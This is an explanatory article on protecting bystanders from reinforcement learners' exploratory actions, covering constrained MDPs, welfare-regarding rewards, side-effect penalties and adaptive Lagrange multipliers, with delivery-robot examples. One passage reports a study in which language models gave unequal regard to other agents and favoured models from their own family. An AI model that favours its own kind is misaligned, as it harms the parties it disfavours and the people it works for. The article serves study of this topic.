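# Protecting bystander agents from a learning system's exploratory actions

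## Exploration, constraints and bystanders: the basic ideas

A machine that learns by trial and error will sometimes make mistakes, and when it works among people, those mistakes may harm someone who has no part in the learning. Suppose a delivery robot already has a route that works along a city pavement. A shorter route, past a bus stop and some café tables, might save two minutes a trip, but the robot has no data on how people move there or how much room they leave. It could get that data by driving through. The delivery company would benefit if the trial went well, but if it went badly, the robot could run over the foot of someone waiting for a bus.

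Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that builds such machines. The learner, the system being trained, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. For the delivery robot, the reward might be ten points for each parcel delivered, minus one point for each minute on the way. The learner's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The rule often gives probabilities, so at a crowded kerb the robot might wait nine times in ten and otherwise edge forward. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. This reward has no term for the people at the bus stop, so unless somebody adds one, they affect training only by slowing the robot down.

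Exploration means taking an action partly to find out what it does, even though another action currently looks better. A learner that never explored would stick with the first passable option it found. In *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe the choice between using what the learner knows and gathering new information as a longstanding problem in the field. The most basic technique in their survey is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), in which the learner picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best.

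If ε is 0.05 and the robot makes 200 decisions an hour, such as whether to pass a pedestrian on the left, on the right or not at all, it will take about ten exploratory actions an hour near people (0.05 × 200 = 10). The true figure is slightly lower, because a random pick is sometimes the action that looked best anyway. That makes about 80 over an eight-hour day, or 4,000 for a fleet of fifty robots. Most will be harmless, such as a needless stop or a wide turn, but nothing in the technique screens out the dangerous ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that ε-greedy makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, and neither do methods that treat every untried action as promising. The paper adds that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a long period, could do more harm than random moves. For example, a robot that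 spends an afternoon testing whether pedestrians jump aside if it never slows down is much more dangerous than one that swerves once at random.

The exploratory period can also be long. Hao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with large neural networks can need millions of interactions even on fairly simple problems. At 200 decisions an hour, one robot would take 5,000 hours to make a million decisions, and 50,000 of them would be random. This is a strong reason to do most of the training in a simulator, where no real pedestrians are at risk. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei nevertheless expected training to move into the real world, because simulators have trouble reproducing complicated things such as human-machine interaction. If they are right, situations involving bystanders are the hardest to simulate.

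### Who is a bystander?

A bystander is a person, robot or AI system that is affected by the learner's actions but neither controls the learner nor chose to take part in its learning. When a delivery robot learns on a pavement, the delivery company is the operator, because it deploys the robot and gains when the robot improves. The customer who ordered the parcel is a user, who asked for the service and can stop using it. A woman at a bus stop and another company's robot coming the other way are both bystanders.

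If the company's other robots train together for the same task, they are fellow learners rather than bystanders. A good deal of research on safety among several agents is about such learners. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a general-purpose set of simulated test tasks by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, uses a fully cooperative setting in which all agents share one reward. In some of the tasks, the "agents" are separate controllers for different parts of a single robot's body. Each agent has its own safety constraints, but all of them gain from the team's success, while the woman at the bus stop does not.

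Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, come closer to her position. They require an exploring robot to protect both itself and its environment, which they take to include other agents. In one example, a robot in a public space plans around pedestrians while they plan around it. They also note that most of the safe-learning methods they review do not account for human-robot interaction.

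Delivery robots can inconvenience pavement users even when no learning is involved. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a woman out for a run had filmed a cluster of the robots blocking her way. Coco, the company that runs them, blamed an error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, and apologised for the inconvenience. Nothing in the report involves exploration, so the incident is not evidence of how often exploration causes problems. It does show how minor a bystander's loss can be, and engineers can easily leave out minor losses when they list the harms that count.

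The definition depends on control and choice, which both come in degrees. A video platform that tests a new way of ranking clips is serving its users and experimenting on them at the same time. They chose to use the platform and may have clicked through its terms, but few of them agreed to the experiment. The delivery company pays its own warehouse staff to work near the robot, but they may not feel free to refuse. Even the pedestrian who steps aside contributes to the learning, because her reaction becomes data on how people behave. It seems best to treat such people as bystanders to the extent that they had no real say, and to expect disagreement about how much say is enough.

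### Harm as a separate number

The usual way to bring safety into reinforcement learning is to record harm in a number of its own, the cost, and to cap it. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With a single cost it reads:

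$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the situation and the action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and 𝔼 is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later events count for less. The cost limit is d. Suppose c equals 1 whenever the robot passes within half a metre of a person, and γ is 0.99. A close pass now counts as 1, and one a hundred steps later counts as about 0.37. The learner may collect as much reward as it can, as long as the expected total of these discounted close passes stays at or below d.

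Keeping reward and cost separate lets a designer state the desired level of safety directly, as a limit on cost. A designer who instead subtracts a fixed penalty for harm from the reward has to guess the penalty's size. Ray and colleagues note that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. A penalty that is too small produces a dangerous robot, and one that is too large may prevent the robot from learning anything.

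The formula does not specify whose harm c measures. Kushwaha and colleagues say a cost function represents some notion of unsafe behaviour or resource use, which covers almost anything. Their examples include a limit on the torque in a robot's joints, which protects the robot's own hardware, and a minimum distance between vehicles, which also protects other road users. In *Safety-Gymnasium* the constraints involve hazardous areas, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called "gremlins". The gremlins are the most like bystanders, but they have no interests of their own.

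If an operator combines several harms into a single cost, the learner can trade them against each other. Suppose a scratch on the robot and a shove to a pedestrian each add 1 to the cost. A policy that produces five scratches a week and no shoves has a cost of 5. A policy that produces four shoves and no scratches has a cost of 4, so it meets a tighter limit. The total also does not reflect how harm is distributed among people. Twenty close passes add the same amount whether they involve twenty strangers or one wheelchair user who lives on the route.

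A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, so an engineer could write one for pedestrians and another for the machine. Someone still has to think of the pedestrians, find a way to measure what happens to them, and choose the limit. Ray and colleagues call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person chooses. For a commercial robot, that person presumably works for the operator.

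Another problem with averages, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), is that an expected total treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. Eckel and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated paths that enter a forbidden zone at a cost of 1 per step. The totals are similar, but one path stays inside for up to eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They therefore propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive costly steps. This helps where harm grows with duration, as when a robot blocks a doorway. It would help less with a single hard collision, which may last only one step.

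### During learning, or only afterwards?

The CMDP formula constrains one policy, but a learner goes through a long series of policies before reaching its final one, and bystanders are exposed to every one that runs in the real world. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the stronger requirement. If the learner uses policy π₁ in its first episode, π₂ in its second and so on up to π_N, the expected cost of each must stay at or below d. They allow poor reward during learning. The learner's regret is its total shortfall in reward, over all episodes, compared with the best safe policy. The operator can tolerate some regret but not a breach of the cost limit, because a good later episode does not undo the harm done in an earlier one.

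Researchers have for some time defined the field's goal as safety during learning as well as afterward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, asked for learners that respect safety constraints both in normal operation and in the initial learning period, and Kushwaha and colleagues put "during training and deployment" into their definition of the goal. Existing methods have lagged behind this goal. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, complain that most existing CMDP work guarantees safety only after the policy has settled, or only on average, even though a single violation may do damage. Wendl and colleagues say that methods with firm guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while those that can handle such tasks typically fail to keep the learner safe as it learns.

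Part of the problem is how algorithms are evaluated. Eckel and colleagues report that many benchmarks compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy. If two delivery robots ended up with the same flawless policy, they would score the same on such a benchmark, even if one had three collisions in training and the other had three hundred. Ray and colleagues recommended also measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps and therefore includes those collisions.

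Some methods can guarantee safety during learning, under certain conditions. Murali and colleagues' learner begins in a set of places that it knows to be safe, and enters a new place only when its measurements indicate that the place is safe and that it can get back. On artificial grids and on real data about Martian terrain, the method broke no safety constraint and found nearly three times as many safe places as an older method. Its guarantee assumes that the danger of each place stays fixed over time, and that danger changes gradually from one place to the next, at a rate with a known upper bound. This is plausible for Martian slopes, where the only thing to protect is the rover. It is not true of a pavement when the schools let out, because a child may now be standing where there was nobody a second ago.

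### Two bodies of work

Protecting bystanders fits only partly into each of two lines of research, safe exploration and the avoidance of side effects. A side effect is a change that a learner makes to its surroundings that is not part of its stated task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, illustrates both problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might cause a side effect by knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. It should also experiment with ways of mopping, and safe exploration aims to prevent dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

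The division follows the source of the engineer's mistake. The robot breaks the vase because the designer wrote an objective that left vases out, and it would still break it with perfect knowledge and unlimited data. The robot puts the mop into the outlet because it does not yet know what will happen. The difference matters little to the people harmed, but it has greatly influenced what researchers study. Leike and colleagues built separate test environments for the two problems and left out multi-agent problems, which they found harder to express on a small grid. In one of their environments, a robot moves through a warehouse corridor where it must often stop to avoid hitting human workers, who do not appear on the grid.

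Concern for other parties has appeared mostly in research on side effects. Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the losses that one party's activity brings to others who did not choose it. They noted that a side effect everyone likes need not be prevented, and that the real aim is to understand other agents and avoid harming their interests. Their discussion of exploration does not take this up, and aims only for bad consequences not to "outweigh the long-term value of exploration". That test is sensible when the same party gets the benefits and bears the consequences. On the pavement, the company gets the value of exploration and the woman at the bus stop bears the consequences, so a net benefit does little to justify the harm to her.

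Work on side effects can also leave out harm done during training. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), a paper about changes that a machine makes to what others know or believe, considers only the effects "resulting from a fully trained policy" and leaves bad behaviour during training to safe exploration. In one of its experiments, a simulated robot crosses a kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. With an ordinary reward, the robot drives over the sign, and the human who comes in next slips and loses ten points. When the reward includes the human's expected welfare, the robot loses two points by taking a detour, and the human does not slip. This reward takes another party into account, whereas some side-effects methods, as Klassen and colleagues note, consider only what the learner itself will be able to do later. But the robot learned to take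 the detour by ε-greedy exploration with ε at 0.4, picking at random in four moves out of ten, and the results do not count what happened in that period. No real person was at risk in the simulation, but a robot that learned the same behaviour in a real kitchen would probably have driven over the sign many times first.

An engineer who wants to protect bystanders can add their welfare to the reward, cap the harm with a constraint (often enforced through an adjustable penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier), or install a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions before the learner carries them out. For any of these methods, it matters whose harm the method counts and whether the protection holds during learning or only afterwards.

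## Adding other agents' welfare to the reward

The obvious remedy for a reward that leaves out bystanders is to include them. *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), presents a general method in which the learner receives its own reward plus a weighted estimate of how well other agents will do after it has finished. The simulated kitchen robot that took a detour around the warning sign learned from a reward of this kind. The other agents follow fixed policies and have no agreement with the learner, like the woman at the bus stop.

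### The formula and its variants

In the basic version the learner acts first, and the others act once its task is over. Its reward at each step is:

$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ ends the task} \end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, r₁ is the learner's own reward, and F(s′) estimates how well the other agents will do from s′ onward. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary selfish learner, while setting α₁ to 0 removes the learner's own reward from the formula.

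F depends on value functions. A value function V gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onward. The learner has no access to the right value function, so the designer supplies a list of candidates and a probability P(V) for each. The candidates may represent different people or different guesses about one person. *Be Considerate* leaves open the hard question of how a learner could obtain a realistic list. A later section discusses that question.

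There are several ways to turn the list into a single number:

| Variant | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Average | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ |
| Worst-off agent | $\min_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_{ij}(s')$, used without the factor α₂ |
| Losses only | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$ |

Suppose the delivery robot ends its shift by parking, and parking across a dropped kerb saves it 5 points. With probability 0.9, the next passer-by is on foot and would lose 1 point by stepping around the robot. With probability 0.1, she uses a wheelchair and would lose 20 points by going back to the last crossing. Her average loss is 2.9 points (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), so with both weights at 1 and no discounting, the robot blocks the kerb. The worst-case variant uses the loss of 20 instead, so the robot parks elsewhere.

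The worst-off variant applies when the designer can tell the agents apart. It first averages over the guesses about each agent (the index j) and then counts only the agent with the lowest weighted result (the index i). If the walker and the wheelchair user will both pass, only the wheelchair user's 20-point loss counts.

The losses-only variant compares each value with its level in the starting situation, s₀. The robot gets no credit for moving a fallen bicycle off the dropped kerb, but it still loses reward if it blocks the kerb. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that the best policy may still be to do some harm and then just enough good to cancel it.

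The choice of variant can change behaviour substantially. In the conference version of *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), six agents enter a room one at a time, each by its own door, to play with a doll. With an ordinary reward, the first agent takes the doll away. If the reward includes the other agents' average welfare, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If the reward includes the welfare of the worst-off agent, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. If the reward counts only losses to the others, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it anywhere else would make agent 6 worse off.

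People on a pavement do not take turns, so the 2021 paper has a second version for agents that act at the same time. At every step, the learner receives a weighted share of the reward the others are probably getting at that moment.

### Two agents and one key

The clearest worked example uses this second version. Two agents enter a small grid world, and each has to make a box and leave. Both need wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, but there is only one key. Steps cost points, and an agent that cannot finish its task loses a further 100. The second agent follows a fixed policy, while the first learns with α₁ at 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three different outcomes as they varied the weight α₂ on the second agent's reward:

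| Weight on the second agent | What the learner does | Learner's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switching points follow from the returns. Returning the key loses the learner 1 point (from −24 to −25) and gains the second agent 90 (from −123 to −33). The learner therefore returns it when 90α₂ is greater than 1, or when α₂ is above 1/90 (about 0.011). Waiting for the second agent to finish loses the learner another 8 points (from −25 to −33) and gains the second agent 8 (from −33 to −25). The learner waits only when 8α₂ is greater than 8, so the second switch comes at α₂ = 1.

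A very small weight is therefore enough to prevent the worst outcome. Raising the weight above 1 only moves 8 points from one agent to the other and leaves the total at −58. In a related test with agents that take turns, a learner with a high weight carried extra materials to the factory for its successor, which lowered the average return of the two.

The first threshold depends heavily on the 100-point penalty for failure, which the designers chose. With a penalty of 10, the second agent would have scored −33 without the key, the same as when the learner returns the key on its way out. Returning it would then never have been worth the extra step, whatever the weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that weights that correct for this are difficult to find.

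With several bystanders, the weights also determine whose interests take priority. In another test, three agents walk to an exit, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody crosses its garden. If the learner puts a weight of 0 on agent 2, it walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 of its own points to build a fence, because agent 3 would otherwise cross the garden too, for a weighted loss of 200. But the fence makes agent 3's walk longer, and agent 3 had no influence over the weight on agent 2.

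### Penalties that preserve the learner's own options

Some better-known methods for avoiding side effects do not mention other agents at all. They penalise the learner for reducing what it could itself do later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β·d from the reward, where β is a weight and d is:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

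R(x; y) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the learner can get from situation x to situation y. The current situation is sₜ, and s′ₜ is a baseline, such as the situation that would exist if the learner had done nothing. The formula averages how much harder each possible situation s is to reach from sₜ than from s′ₜ. Smashing a vase makes every situation with the vase intact unreachable, so it carries a penalty even though nobody specified one for breaking vases.

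Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces situations with a set of extra goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the learner could collect on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in one set of tests. One of the test grids contains a human who paces back and forth and disappears if the learner bumps into him. The penalty has no term for his injury, so it reflects the collision only through the change in the reward the learner could collect on its random goals once he is gone.

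A learner rewarded for preserving only its own ability to do possible future tasks also protects a bystander when the two happen to need the same things. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this reward with their own in a shared kitchen. In the first test, a learner with an ordinary reward leaves the fridge open, and the food spoils. A learner rewarded for preserving its own abilities takes one extra step to close the fridge, because it may have to make a salad later. This also leaves food for the next cook.

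In the second test, the next cook has a peanut allergy that the learner does not share. A learner that values only its own future tasks cleans the kitchen, which takes one step, but does not disinfect it, which takes two. The next cook then cannot use the kitchen. In a third test, a tall learner puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. When the reward includes the next cook's prospects, the learner disinfects the kitchen and puts the salt within reach. A reward based only on the learner's own options would also fail to stop a delivery robot that can climb kerbs from blocking a dropped kerb, because the robot loses no options by doing so.

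Preserving options can also harm a bystander directly. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. The learner can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. When the baseline was the starting situation, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation led the learner to take the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the dish, the learner can no longer reach any situation that contains it, and is penalized for the loss.

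The remedy is to compare the learner's effects with those of a default policy, such as doing nothing. The customer would eat the sushi if the learner did nothing, so the learner loses no reward for letting it happen. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proved in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that, in settings without chance events, a reward built on this comparison gives the learner no incentive to interfere. In their sushi test, the learner interfered once per episode without the default policy and never with it.

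But the learner is then not penalized for any harm that would have happened by default. In an example from the 2018 paper, a car is on a winding road and the default is to do nothing. The car would crash if the learner did nothing, so the learner gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Following the road would be a better default, but that kind of default is hard to define for tasks in general.

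A bystander can also lose control over events even when every situation stays reachable. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user on a grid shared with a bystander. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

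The 96 per cent came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In other layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it did not help the user. Relative reachability would miss some losses of this kind, because a situation can remain reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer bring it about.

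Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's influence to the assistant's reward, giving her the same weight as the user. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new reward increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. This method requires information only about what the bystander can do, not what she wants, though even that may be too much to assume in a crowd. Yang and colleagues chose equal weights for convenience, since there is no agreement on who should come first.

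### Imagining the other's place

If the designer has no list of value functions, the learner can use its own experience as a stand-in. This is the idea of Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. Q-learning is a standard method in which the learner estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. The empathic version keeps two sets of estimates. The first is the usual selfish one. For the second, the program constructs an imaginary situation in which the learner and the other agent have swapped places, and looks up how good that situation would be by the selfish estimates. It then mixes the two values:

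$$y_{\text{emp}} = \beta\, y_{\text{self}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{\text{swapped}},a)$$

Here y_self is the usual target for the selfish estimates, and β is a selfishness weight (different from the β in relative reachability). When β is 1, the learner is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is 0, it considers only the other agent. The learner uses the mixed estimates to choose its actions.

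In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could hurt the other in a collision. The more selfish robots hurt the cat more often and survived longer, since the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found a way to survive without hurting it. In a second test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to its owner, and each additional one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that took all nine got 5.4 points, while a split of five and four was worth 7.4 points in total. The most equal division came at a selfishness of 0.5.

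The method assumes that what is good or bad for the learner is good or bad for the other agent. This is plausible for falls and collisions, but Bussmann and colleagues note that it fails for other rewards. For example, a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. A delivery robot with a hard plastic shell might also learn that a bump at walking pace does it no harm, and so treat the same bump as harmless to a toddler.

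In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a more recent version of the idea, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw happen to the others. They tested this in three games in which selfish play hurts the group. In one, for example, an agent has to clean a river, for no reward, so that apples keep growing for everyone. The best of these agents did better than ordinary learners in all three games and, in two, matched agents that could see the others' true rewards.

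In the main experiments, however, all the agents had the same reward function. When reward functions differ, an agent's estimate measures what it would have gained in the other agent's place, which may not be what the other agent gained. All the agents were also learning, so the results provide little evidence about bystanders.

### What a price on harm allows

Every method so far weighs harm against task reward, so a learner will still cause harm if the gain is large enough. In the key example, with a weight of 0.5, the second agent's loss of 90 points counts as 45, so the learner returns the key. If keeping the key had saved the learner 46 points instead of 1, it would have kept it. A higher weight raises the gain needed, but for any finite weight, some task reward is large enough to outweigh the harm. The operator normally sets both the weight and the task reward.

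Krakovna and colleagues present it as an advantage that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid this however much anyone wanted the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the broken eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut does not outweigh a broken vase. A penalty also suits minor harms to people, since a delivery robot could hardly move if it were forbidden to delay a pedestrian by even a second. But the eggs belong to the person who wants the omelette, so the argument is much weaker for serious harm to a bystander.

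Very high weights tend to stop the learner from doing anything, so they do not solve the problem. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, finishing the task ends the learner's ability to pursue any of its extra goals, which makes the penalty fraction exactly 1. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty weight of λ, the learner gets 1 − λ for finishing. This is negative for any λ above 1, and at those weights the learner never finished.

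Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, found much the same in a larger test world, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and a careless learner destroys them. They penalised the learner for every cell that differed from its starting state. At a moderate penalty it still did considerable damage, and at larger ones it tended to do nothing. Where new cells appeared at random, the penalty also gave it a reason to destroy them. Without any penalty, side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training as the learner became more focused, but further improvement at the task did not make it safer. This version of SafeLife has no other agents, so it measures only damage to the surroundings.

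The basic formula in *Be Considerate* penalizes the learner for others' losses only when its task ends, so a learner may avoid the penalty by never finishing. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Going on forever then gives a total reward of −100 (−1/(1 − 0.99)). If finishing would bring a penalty of 150, the learner does better to keep going. For example, a delivery robot might circle the block forever because it would obstruct someone wherever it parked. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this problem disappears for the average variant if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the learner is always able to finish, because going on forever would then give an infinitely negative total reward.

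These experiments used grids or simple games. The section on driving describes a more realistic example, a highway controller that included other drivers' fuel use in its objective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a penalty similar to attainable utility preservation to text-based games and coding tasks. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

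*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five language models weigh another agent's interests in realistic working environments when nobody has added a welfare term. In one environment, a model's jobs fill a shared computing queue that has just enough capacity to meet its deadline, and a second agent can run nothing unless the model gives up some of its places. Grok 4.3 gave up places most readily, followed by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, which was studied in more detail, showed more regard for other agents across the tests when helping them required less sacrifice, as would a learner that puts a finite weight on others' welfare. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated models from their own family better than others. The study measured behaviour, not motives, so it does not show what an explicit welfare term would do, but it suggests that a system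 can end up with unequal weights on different bystanders without anyone having chosen them.

### Harm before the term takes effect

A welfare term does not affect exploratory actions that the learner picks at random, and early in training nearly all of its actions can be random. Turner and colleagues let their learner act at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes, and one time in five after that. An episode could last 20 steps, so the learner could make up to 80,000 random moves before the penalty affected any choice. The delivery robot, at 200 decisions an hour, would need 400 hours to make that many. Bussmann and colleagues also began with purely random actions, and reduced the share of random actions to 1 per cent over a million steps.

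The learner's deliberate choices are not much safer at first. In the basic version of *Be Considerate*, the penalty arrives only at the end of the task, and Q-learning passes it back to earlier actions over many episodes. A learner will generally have to take the key away, probably more than once, before its estimates reflect the penalty. The agents of Mohamed and colleagues train for an initial period with the social term switched off because their reward models are not yet good enough to use.

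Exploratory actions in a simulator harm no one, and Turner and colleagues, like Klassen and colleagues, set out to study only the final policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point out that methods against side effects can be combined with methods for safe exploration. On a real pavement, the learner would need some other protection for bystanders from the start, at least until its estimates of their welfare were good enough to act on.

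## Limiting harm to others with a constraint

A constraint prevents the learner from trading harm for reward, as it can under a fixed penalty. The training algorithm keeps raising the penalty weight, called the Lagrange multiplier (λ), while the learner exceeds the limit on harm.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost, and d the cost limit. The algorithm looks for a solution to:

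$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

It alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ to the cost it has measured. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the usual rule for the adjustment:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

The weight λ grows while the cost is above the limit, shrinks while it is below, and never becomes negative. The number η sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

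Suppose the delivery robot may make two close passes a day (d = 2), η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0. A shortcut past the bus stop leads to ten close passes a day and saves 15 points, or 1.5 points per pass. The robot therefore takes the shortcut whenever λ is below 1.5:

| Day | λ during the day | Close passes | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
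| 4 | 1.4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 to 8 | 2.2, falling to 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 after day 8 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 10 | 2.2 |

In the first four days the robot makes 30 close passes, although the limit allows eight. From day 4 it repeats a five-day cycle of one bad day and four perfect ones, which averages exactly two passes a day. An operator who checked only the average would find nothing wrong. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so they usually swing less sharply. In the ideal solution, λ stays at 1.5 and the robot takes the shortcut one time in five.

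Swings are still a common problem. According to the textbook, a λ that changes too slowly lets the learner break the limit, and one that changes too aggressively makes it overcautious. *SGPC* (2026) attributes recurrent unsafe behaviour to the process seen on days 3 and 4 of the example, in which λ falls once the policy is safe, the reward dominates again, and the policy may leave the safe region. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) proposed one remedy, which is to make λ also depend on the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing.

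With a fixed penalty, an operator can get more harm accepted by raising the task reward. The multiplier, although it swings, prevents this on average. If the operator doubled the reward for speed, so that the shortcut saved 30 points, λ would climb to around 3 and the long-run average would still be two close passes a day. To get more harm accepted, the operator would have to raise the limit openly.

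### Why early policies break the limit

The rule raises λ only after the learner has exceeded the limit, so bystanders bear the excess first. Starting with a large λ does not solve this. A new learner does not yet know which actions lead to close passes, so its first policies may be dangerous whatever the penalty. Even if a robot avoided every close pass at λ = 5, λ would fall by 0.2 a day, and the robot would try the shortcut on day 19.

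Rare harm makes the delay worse. If a robot knocks someone over once in 10,000 trips, the measured harm is zero on almost every trip, and λ keeps falling until an accident happens.

### What a safe learner has to know in advance

A learner cannot be safe from its first episode without prior knowledge. As Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the world responds to it. Several recent methods promise safety throughout learning, but each depends on what the designer can supply at the start.

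It helps to give the learner a cautious policy that already works. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the learner explores while keeping a running total of cost. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of what the cautious policy would cost from then on. Suppose the limit is 2, a robot has accumulated 1.2, and the forecast after the proposed action is 0.5 plus 0.4 for uncertainty. The sum, 2.1, exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. As the robot collects data, the allowance for uncertainty shrinks and the robot can explore further. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, provided the cautious policy is safe under every model of the world that is plausible at the start. A safety filter, covered in a later section, checks the danger of each action instead of a running total.

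Vignola and colleagues instead test each new policy on a set of sampled models, each a different guess about how the system behaves. They accept a policy only if its predicted cost is below the limit, minus a margin, in every model. With a limit of 2, a margin of 0.2 and predictions of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9, they would reject the policy because one prediction is above 1.8, even though the average is below 1.5. In two simulated balancing tasks, the full method never broke the limit, while a version that used only the average model broke it in both. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car driving around tyres, and measured cost as the energy lost in collisions. The car stayed safe while it improved, but it began with a model trained on recordings of real driving. The proof requires a known bound on the model's error and at least one policy that is safe under every model within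 that bound.

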